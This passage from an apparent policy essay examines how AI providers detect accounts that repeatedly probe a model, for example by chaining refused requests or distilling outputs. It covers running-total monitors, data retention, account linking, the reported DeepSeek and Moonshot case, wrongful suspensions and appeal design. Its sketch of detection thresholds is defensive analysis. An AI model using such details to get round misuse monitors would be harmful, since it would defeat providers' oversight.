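Providers can detect a series of attempts without storing much data. The sequential test requires only one number per account, a running total of the evidence, which the provider can update with each request before deleting the text. Khilar's monitor compares each week with the previous four, but in principle the provider could keep only statistical summaries of those weeks and no individual requests. The 2025 monitor by Brown and colleagues stores at most 30 requests per person, but it keeps the ones that look worst, which for an honest user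 may also be the most private.

A reviewer who sees only a running total can tell that an account is unusual, but not whether the cause is a deliberate search or a stuck program. A customer contesting a suspension also has no evidence to cite. One compromise is to keep the text only when an account crosses the threshold for review, delete it after a fixed period and state this in the contract. Customers with a strict no-storage agreement would then have to accept this exception for sensitive subjects or lose access to those subjects. Deleting the text sooner also makes long campaigns harder to reconstruct.

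Linking accounts can also expose people who have good reason to use a model anonymously. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The same methods could identify a dissident or a journalist's source. A provider can reduce that danger by letting only a small team see the linking data and by using it only to investigate serious misuse.

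Resale can affect people who never dealt with the provider. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies passed their own customers' prompts, including sensitive military and government data, to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Those customers are very unlikely to have agreed to Anthropic's terms on storage and review, and if Anthropic closes the accounts, they may lose a service without learning why.

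Wrongful suspensions are certain at this scale. In the earlier example, suspending every account with four straight refusals would cut off 106 honest customers to stop one searcher. An individual might lose a writing aid, but a company could lose the product it sells because one of its programs got stuck overnight. Blocking only the sensitive subject while a reviewer looks at the case would limit the damage.

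For an appeal to be fair, the provider must give the customer a reason they can respond to. It can name the subject and dates of the requests without publishing the threshold, and a second reviewer can decide the appeal. People running searches against the model will appeal too, and Cisco Talos's logs show people claiming permission they couldn't prove, so reviewers should ask for evidence, such as a contract with the company being tested.

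Appeals are a poor measure of how often the provider suspends accounts by mistake. Suppose it suspends 1,000 accounts, 200 of the owners appeal and 150 win. The share of mistaken suspensions could be anywhere from 15%, if everyone who didn't appeal was guilty, to 95%, if they were all innocent. Some innocent people may not know that they can appeal, and others may give up and open an account elsewhere. To find the real rate, the provider would have to review a random sample of all its suspensions.
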